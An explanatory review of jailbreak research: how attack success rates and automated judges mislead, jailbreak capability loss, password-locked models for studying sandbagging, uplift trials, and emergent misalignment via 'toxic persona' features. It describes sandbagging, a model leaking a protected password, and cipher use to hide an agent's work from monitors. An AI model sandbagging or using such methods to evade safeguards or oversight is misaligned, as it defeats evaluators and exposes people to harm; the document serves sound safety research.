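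The first success rates were often lower than those reported earlier. The most popular prompt from Albert's Jailbreak Chat site worked on 90% of the behaviours with the open model Vicuna but on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Strings of the kind Zou and colleagues invented worked on only 3% of the behaviours with Llama 2. Chao and colleagues think their harder requests and stricter judge explain most of the difference.

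They also paired each harmful behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, even without added defences. Its resistance to jailbreaks therefore came with heavy over-refusal, which the attack success rate (ASR) alone does not measure.

### Testing the judges

By 2026, several groups were studying the judges. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks fill replies with irrelevant material, such as story details, which confuses the judge. Their system splits a reply into short pieces and selects those that bear on the original question. It checks the selection for relevance and brevity, revises it if necessary and judges only the final selection. It counts an attack as a success if the model understood the request and answered it completely.

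Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 replies that they had hand-labelled, none of which contained a stock refusal. It agreed with 97.27% of their labels, while eight existing methods agreed with between 29.09% and 80.89%. But the published figures imply that only 73 of the replies were successes, so a method that marked every reply as a failure, as one of the eight did, would have agreed with 77.88% of the labels. More impressively, JailMeter identified 69 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted only five other replies as successes.

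The comparison favours JailMeter because the human labels followed the definition of success that JailMeter was built to apply. The StrongREJECT method found only about a quarter of the successes, but it measures something somewhat different. JailMeter's definition also requires a complete answer, but it doesn't require the answer to be correct.

A cheaper judge can miss successes as well as report false ones. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models use the same rubric to label the same 900 replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. On another 900 replies, from a different chatbot, one small Llama model found no compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found it in 19.9%.

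The Llama model's labels still matched those of Bin Safi's reference judge on 78.0% of that second set, because most of the replies were obvious refusals. Its mistakes were mainly on the harmful answers, most of which it labelled as evasions. Small judges did this especially often when the answer was written as a story or a historical account. A researcher who used such a judge to save money could conclude that an unsafe chatbot was safe. Reporting the number of replies under each label would expose the problem, since hundreds of evasions and no compliance would look odd.

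Bin Safi had no definitive labels to show which judge was right, but human raters found more compliance than the reference judge on the same sample of the first set (27.1% against 16.5%). Even a capable judge needs rules for awkward cases, such as when a user asks how to steal card details and the chatbot explains how to protect them. Counting such replies as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

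In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers from Munich and Montreal studied false successes. They ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, used an automated judge to pick out replies that seemed harmful, and collected 6,642 human labels for those replies. Four other automated judges did little better than guessing at telling the truly harmful replies from the rest in a sample with equal numbers of each. Averaging their verdicts did not help much, because the judges sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

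The researchers tested the judges only on replies that had already misled or convinced another judge. This left out the easy cases, including nearly all the plain refusals, so the result does not mean that automated judges are useless in general. But the replies they tested are the ones that determine an ASR, especially when the attacker makes many tries. One of the attacks, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported ASR in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

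Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. If a judge reports an attack success rate of 80% but people confirm half of its flagged replies, the corrected rate is 40%. This removes false successes but does not add back real ones that the judge missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, because the judge may have flagged that one by mistake.

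A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which replies it is judging. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 78.3% of the replies in JailbreakBench's collection and 80.3% of those in JailMeter's, but on as few as 45% of one group in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Newer judges still have problems. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, two recently released judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models.

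### Eight attacks, three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied how the choice of judge and the number of tries together affect the measured success rate. They ran eight known attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged the results using keyword matching, a trained classifier, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the success rate over all 150 combinations of request and model.

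| Attack | Keywords | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting of the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Strings found by the method of Zou and colleagues | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
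| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful attack when scored by the keywords or the classifier, but the least successful when scored by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna replies selected using the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the task, so these replies contained no refusal but did not answer the request either.

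The rubric was sometimes more lenient than the other measures. The classifier rejected every reply to the layered fiction, but the rubric passed more than a third. Persuasion on Vicuna had a 100% success rate under the rubric and 92% under keyword matching, presumably because some useful answers contained a phrase from the refusal list.

The ranking of two attacks also reversed when researchers changed the number of tries. On Vicuna, under the rubric, rewriting initially beat layered fiction by 64% to 32%, but it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and layered fiction only one. When the researchers limited each attack to five, layered fiction won by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

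In another experiment, the researchers used no jailbreak. They gave Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in the original wording, with the software's default amount of randomness. When given each request only once, the model had produced no successes under any of the three judges. After 100 tries, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researchers checked the replies themselves and put the rate at about 42%, which they describe as an informal estimate.

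The 42% and 50% figures suggest that Llama 2's safety training made harmful answers rare but still possible, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be the judge's errors. Either way, a chatbot that refuses a request once may answer it on another try.

The study is much better evidence about measurement than about which attack is best. It covers three small models and 50 requests, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results varied by chance. They also had not checked the accuracy of their Qwen3 judge, and the same model helped write or select prompts for two of the attacks. One of these was persuasion, so its first place under the rubric may be partly due to the judge's bias toward prompts it had helped produce. The researchers' records also leave some doubt about which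 responses each judge received. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 96.0% to 2.7%, especially since the Vicuna replies show how the gap arose.

### When two rates can be compared

Some of these problems would remain even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that does not show that the new treatment is better. The researchers argue that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate estimates its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

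Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study of Llama 2. The study reported an attack success rate of 89% for a method that varied the model's generation settings, against 31% for the strings of Zou and colleagues. But it counted the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, and only one response for the rival method. If a single response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

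Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that study. Under most settings, about 20% of single responses succeeded, regardless of the amount of randomness. But the success rate for the best of 49 responses rose as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others. The settings helped mainly because the attacker could try many times, which can turn a slight chance into a likely success.

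Repeating a plain request can rival more elaborate jailbreaks. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with randomness set high, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% with about the same number of tries. The judges differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it unclear how much the jailbreak added. A fair test would give the plain request as many tries as the attack.

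Poorly chosen requests can also undermine a comparison. The same 160 requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps, which no provider's policy would plausibly forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such a list may show only that the chatbot answers acceptable questions. The lobbying questions that Shen and colleagues used had the same problem.

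A judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate for both chatbots. For one response per request, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on two chatbots. On the first chatbot's replies, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures. On the second's, it recognises 76% and wrongly passes 16%. It is right 80% of the time in both cases, but it reports an ASR of 60% for the first chatbot and 46% for the second.

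The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

These objections apply to rates, particularly when they are used to claim that one attack or chatbot is better than another. A single harmful answer, verified by an expert, proves that a weakness exists. An ASR can still be useful when a company runs the same test before and after a change, though a new safeguard may alter the style of the replies and so change the errors the judge makes.

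### Questions to ask of a published rate

Nguyen and colleagues, Bin Safi, and Chouldechova and colleagues all end with advice on what researchers should report. It also gives readers a way to examine a success rate:

- **What did the researchers count?** They may have counted any reply without a refusal, a clear attempt to help, or a complete and useful answer. The percentage may also refer to responses or to goals.
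- **How many tries did each goal get?** The same number should apply to the attacks under comparison and to the plain request without an attack.
- **Who judged the replies, and who checked the judge?** A check is most useful if it covers the same chatbots and attacks. The exact version of the judge matters, and so does whether the attacker used it to choose prompts.
- **Would a good chatbot refuse these requests?** A few examples are often enough to tell. The rate of refusals on similar harmless requests shows whether a low ASR comes from refusing too much.
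- **How many goals were there?** By the calculation that Souly and colleagues use, 313 goals are enough to estimate a rate to within about five percentage points, with 90% confidence. With 50 goals the margin is about twelve points, before allowing for any error by the judge.
- **Which system did the researchers attack?** A result for a small open-weight model may not apply to a commercial chatbot with classifiers, and an ASR by itself leaves out the time and money that the attack took.

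Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. If the researchers kept every response, others can judge the responses again under a different definition of success or count fewer tries. With only the final percentage, they would have to rerun the experiment, which may be impossible once a company has changed or withdrawn the chatbot.

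## What does a jailbreak show about what a model can do?

A chatbot that refuses to help with a weapon may know a great deal about the subject or almost nothing, and its refusal doesn't show which. Developers need to know this to decide how strongly to protect a new model. So before testers conclude that a model can't do something dangerous, they try to remove its refusals or get around them, which researchers call capability elicitation.

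*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself, so it could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a model possesses an ability even if the ability appears only after a jailbreak.

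The definition makes it much easier to prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. One good prompt can be enough to show the capability, but even after a hundred failed prompts, a better one might exist. Things other than refusal can also hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

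### Ways past a refusal

Jailbreaking the released model tests the same system that an attacker would face. But a failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have worked, the jailbreak may have impaired the model's performance, or the model may have lacked the information to answer.

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Because refusals could have lowered the scores in several biology tests, Anthropic took some of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model.

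A helpful-only model is an imperfect substitute for the released one. Anthropic's version still refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the risky biology tasks, though the company thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Reviewers also found that the model proposed overoptimistic plans and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic says these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version, in which case the tests would slightly understate the released model's knowledge.

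For cybersecurity, Anthropic ran its capability benchmarks on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards turned off. In one benchmark, the model had to turn known crashes in a test version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no such scores for Fable 5.1 because Fable's classifiers fired consistently during these tests and sent the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores would have measured Opus. The Mythos results therefore indicate what an attacker could do with Fable if a jailbreak removed every safeguard without making the answers worse. They don't show how much of that ability a real jailbreak would preserve.

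Testers can also train the model further on examples of the task done well. This can overcome refusals, sandbagging and a poor choice of prompt all at once. However, it requires access to the model's parameters or to a service that trains it, and somebody has to produce the examples. Extensive training may also give the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had.

### Password-locked models

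Researchers can't easily tell whether an elicitation method works, because nobody knows how much hidden ability a real model has. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities in models with about seven billion parameters. They trained the models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it. The main tasks were writing code, explaining errors in code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

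On tasks that required long answers, further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on examples from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when the researchers had locked each with its own password.

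The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model improved but remained well short of its full ability, however many they gave it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude as examples.

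Good examples may not exist for tasks that no human can do well, but testers may still be able to recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see if it works. The researchers therefore also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. This recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it seldom produced a correct solution to reward. The method failed completely on a model locked to produce random text.

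Later researchers applied the same design to larger or more strongly locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that one correct demonstration was again enough to recover the hidden ability, this time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that training on examples unlocked even a strongly locked 14-billion-parameter model, but reinforcement learning did not. Reinforcement learning therefore looks less dependable than it did in 2024.

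All these researchers hid the abilities themselves. A model that hid one for some other reason might be harder to unlock, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns about its own results. Locks added after training may be unusually shallow. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a tougher lock, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

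Password-locked models are much less informative about jailbreaks. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaking, so a prompt that unlocked one would prove little. Researchers have to measure the answers a jailbreak produces to find out how much ability it recovers.

### Answers that get worse under attack

Souly and colleagues attributed much of the exaggeration in reported success rates to jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. A low StrongREJECT score on a forbidden question could not confirm this, because the model might have been reluctant rather than less able. They therefore ran two experiments in which willingness should not have affected the results.

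In one experiment, researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to the StrongREJECT questions and gave the altered questions to Dolphin, an open model trained to answer anything. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from a broad test of knowledge and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often stopped ordinary chatbots from refusing tended to produce worse answers.

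Part of this pattern may come from the researchers' use of keyword matching to measure willingness, which would have counted nonsense as a willing answer. The lower scores on harmless questions are harder to dismiss. But an attacker does not have to use a typical jailbreak. When Souly and colleagues chose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each forbidden question, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model all scored close to the maximum.

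In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss more directly. Checking a weapon recipe takes an expert, and nobody knows how well the model could have answered without the jailbreak. So the researchers used questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models treat them as forbidden. They instructed three Llama models to refuse the subject or, for the two smaller ones, trained them to refuse it.

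For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to be about crimes and weapons without changing the numbers, and the model refused 92.8% of them. To check that the strange wording wasn't what made the problems hard, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

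jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it.

The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced the Llama models' accuracy only slightly, as did training them to answer again. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the request reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%, even though the researchers had told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. Some attacks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. There was no clear relation between how often an attack got answers and how good those answers were.

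In the harmless version of one problem, Claude correctly worked out that one worker would earn 20 kilograms of cargo more than another. When the cargo was drugs, a jailbreak got Claude to answer with a detailed explanation, but Claude made a mistake partway through and arrived at 7 kilograms. A judge that looked only for a clear, willing answer would miss the error and count this as a success.

### The loss in newer models

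Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion, which suggested that the tax would not shrink as models improved. Newer evidence contradicts this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug-bounty participants and expert testers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

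Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as it needed. The table gives accuracy on three of the five tests, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Model | Planning DNA cloning | Biology knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 57.6% → 39.7% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% |
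| Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% → 48.4% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 75.8% → 62.7% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 75.8% → 62.7% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 85.9% → 70.9% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 97.0% → 73.2% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

Ciphers explain much of the difference between models. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the question in a cipher or other code, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, so they never reached the scientific question. Extra thinking also helped a lot. Without it, Opus 4.6 lost about as much performance as Opus 4.5.

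The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The largest Llama model answered 82.8% of the biology questions correctly before any attack, about the same as Haiku 4.5 on a similar set. The strongest model that Nikolić and colleagues tested was therefore roughly as good at these questions as the weakest Claude model. Their most damaging attacks also used another model to rewrite the request, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates.

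An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to the best one. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated method. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the method got past Anthropic's classifier between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text the attack adds misleads the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the addition and answer. Versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not degrade the answers more.

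Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy more on tasks that require more reasoning. On average, jailbroken models lost 21.8% of their accuracy on the graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the biology knowledge questions. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differ in length and subject. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 longer research tasks, in which it used tools and delegated work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the ordinary questions.

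The 40% figure is weak evidence that jailbroken models are safer when they work as agents, because the researchers adapted the jailbreaks crudely. An agent would have to write in cipher throughout to hide its work from a monitor, but the researchers' agent lapsed into plain text in about a quarter to three quarters of its turns. An attacker who designed a jailbreak for agents might lose much less performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it worse.

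The evidence comes from one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past that company's classifiers. The questions were also harmless, so the results apply to weapons only if jailbreaks cause the same loss on dangerous questions. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers let researchers use versions of their models without refusal training, which would let them check this.

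### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 harmless problems that require written answers. A tester then gives it the same problems using two different jailbreaks, and the model answers all of them both times. It gets 78 right with jailbreak A and 30 right with jailbreak B. The tax is (80 − 78)/80, or 2.5%, for A and (80 − 30)/80, or 62.5%, for B. If the judge only looked for refusals, both jailbreaks would have a success rate of 100%.

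The tester now tries 100 dangerous problems, which the model always refuses without a jailbreak. With jailbreak B, it solves 15. On the harmless problems, B preserved only 30/80, or 37.5%, of the model's accuracy. If it does the same damage here, the undamaged model could solve about 15/0.375, or 40, of the dangerous problems. Jailbreak A should then produce about 39 correct answers, which the tester can check by trying it. Someone who had never run the harmless problems might see only the 15 correct answers and decide that the model was not much of a threat.

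This correction is accurate only if B lowers performance equally on both sets of problems. If the dangerous problems need more reasoning, B may lower performance on them more, and 40 would be too low.

Jailbreak A can be better evidence of what a model can do even if jailbreak B is the better attack. Suppose the chatbot's safeguards blocked A on 70 of every 100 dangerous problems but never blocked B. An attacker who tried each of 100 problems once would get about 12 correct answers with A and 15 with B. A tester would still learn more from A, because 12 correct out of the 30 problems that got through is a much better guide to what the model knows than 15 out of 100.

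If a jailbroken model answers a dangerous question correctly, and an expert has checked the answer, this proves that the model could produce it. This holds only if the prompt did not contain the solution and the model was unlikely to have guessed it, so one correct choice on a multiple-choice test is not enough. A poor answer proves much less, since the jailbreak may have made the answer worse. A developer has a better case that a capability is absent if a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse, also fails with several styles of prompt and after further training on good examples. Even then, somebody may later find a method that works.

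### Capability and uplift

A model can have a dangerous capability and still be of little use to an attacker. If it correctly explains something found in standard textbooks, the attacker may save a few minutes but gains nothing else. Uplift is what the model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

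The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes such a trial run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The difference between the groups' grades is an estimate of how much Claude helped, but with so few people, chance could easily affect it. Even a good plan is also still far from a working weapon.

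Because the safeguards were off, the trial measured the uplift from the model's full capabilities. A jailbreak could give less uplift, since participants would have to get past the safeguards and might receive worse answers. The measured uplift would also depend on what the comparison group could use. If other chatbots would answer the same questions freely, comparing the jailbroken model only with basic internet resources would exaggerate what the jailbreak added.

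Expert ratings are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2 (help that saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Yet the model scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.221, so a model can evidently outscore experts on a test without being a world-class adviser.

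Uplift also depends on who is using the model. People who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a strategy for protecting crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had the model, so there was no way to check whether they were right.

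## What does a jailbreak show about a model's alignment?

Alignment concerns what a model tends to do, not what it can do. Developers usually call a model aligned if it behaves as they intend, and a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon plainly doesn't. People disagree about whether one such answer reveals anything about how the chatbot usually behaves. Some researchers take it as a sign that safety training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it. Others see a security failure, in which somebody has deceived an assistant that would otherwise behave well. Refusals and values may also be largely separate, so that a model can lose its refusals without becoming malicious.

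### Good behaviour under attack

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a chatbot can be harmless with nearly all its users and still do harm when someone searches for the worst input. They called good behaviour under such an attack "adversarial alignment". They looked for these inputs mainly to find out how badly a model could behave, much as a carmaker might test a self-driving car in situations that nobody is likely to stage on purpose. Security engineers, by contrast, look for them because a real attacker might use them.

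In the researchers' first tests, two existing programs for finding attacks nearly always failed to make Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce a chosen toxic phrase. To check whether the programs were simply bad at searching, the researchers built problems with known solutions. For each one, they had already found by brute force an input that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a particular unlikely word. The better program solved only 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as much text. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore little evidence that Vicuna was secure.

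Attacks using images were much easier than attacks using text alone. Carlini and colleagues altered the images they gave to three open systems that accept images and text, and got the toxic phrase they wanted every time. They guessed that a better search method would do the same with text alone. A month later, Zou and colleagues largely confirmed this with their own method.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's behavior in ordinary use is a poor predictor of its behavior under attack. They are much weaker evidence that the models had a hidden tendency to be abusive, because if a doctored picture can make a model output any phrase the attacker chooses, the phrase reflects the attacker's choice more than anything about the model.

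Three results give more support to the idea that training suppresses harmful answers without removing the ability to give them: the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, and the success of repeating a request. But a well-meaning model would also have that ability, just as a chemist who would never poison anyone still knows which chemicals are poisonous.

How much a model's worst-case behavior matters depends on what the model can do. Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. If those researchers are right, one failure could be devastating even if the model behaves well on average.

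### Fooling a well-meaning assistant

On one view, a jailbreak shows a lack of security, which developers can try to improve without supposing that the model's values are bad. A pharmacist who accepts a convincing forged prescription has made a mistake, but that doesn't mean the pharmacist wants to supply drug dealers. A chatbot is less able to catch a lie, since it usually can't phone the doctor or see who is asking.

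OpenAI (2025) ran a test that fits this view. It told several of its own and Anthropic's models to act as a maths tutor who guides students but never gives them the answer, and then tried to persuade the models to reveal it. They all resisted far-fetched stories, such as a prize that let the tutor break the rules for a day. Plausible stories worked much better, especially if they suggested authority or urgency. The most effective was a calm request from someone claiming to be a colleague evaluating the tutor's teaching, which worked on all but one of the models. A well-meaning human tutor might well have given that colleague the answer.

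In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a model often can't recognise a harmful request even if nobody lies to it. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology, not weapons.

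Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Otherwise they want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. An email scanner can check the link that the model never received, and an investigator who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has far more information than a model responding to a single request. They think every model is open to misuse, so they would use red teaming for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than to test whether a model can be misused.

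This argument is mostly about misuse that needs no jailbreak, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe jailbreaks as potentially fixable. The argument shows that a chatbot nobody could jailbreak might still help a criminal, but it is less convincing as a reason to neglect the model. A 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected to blanket statements on either side, since some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also relied on the claim that information about creating pathogens was readily available online. That premise is weaker for a model like Claude Mythos 5.1, which outscores experts on a virology test.

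Deception explains some jailbreaks much better than others. A user who falsely claims to be a researcher deceives the model, but a string of gibberish contains no false claim, and a request in cipher means the same as it does in plain English. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 correctly identified a user's message as an attempt to extract a password, reasoned that it should return nothing, and then revealed the password while explaining its decision. The model understood what the user wanted, and nothing suggests that it was trying to help, so the failure looks more like carelessness.

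### Losing refusals without becoming malicious

If refusals and values are separate, a model that has stopped refusing should still behave decently when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Research on "emergent misalignment" offers a way to test this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the code alone was not responsible. Insecure code had no such effect when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for it, such as testing a security scanner.

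In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. One of the models was a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It was therefore always in roughly the state that a jailbreaker tries to create for one conversation.

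The helpful-only model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. The models trained on insecure code or bad advice misbehaved much more broadly. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The bad examples had much the same effect on the helpful-only model as on the ordinary one. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples, helpful-only models ended up more misaligned than safety-trained ones.

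This is strong evidence against treating a successful jailbreak as proof of malice. Answering a harmful question because the user asked is different from volunteering harm to a user who didn't want it. The two behaviors aren't completely separate, though, because the helpful-only model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. Wang and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of training it to answer everything.

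A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while still judging them to be harmful. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that models equally willing to comply with harmful requests differed in whether they still judged those requests to be harmful.

### The villain in the training data

Role-play jailbreaks may affect more than refusals. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations down into features, each of which corresponds to a direction. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for giving wrong answers, DAN, the character from the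 early ChatGPT jailbreaks, appeared in some models' reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. A DAN prompt may therefore make a model behave for a while like a character who wants to do harm, which a cipher presumably would not. The shared feature doesn't show that a DAN prompt changes a model's behavior as broadly or for as long as further training does.

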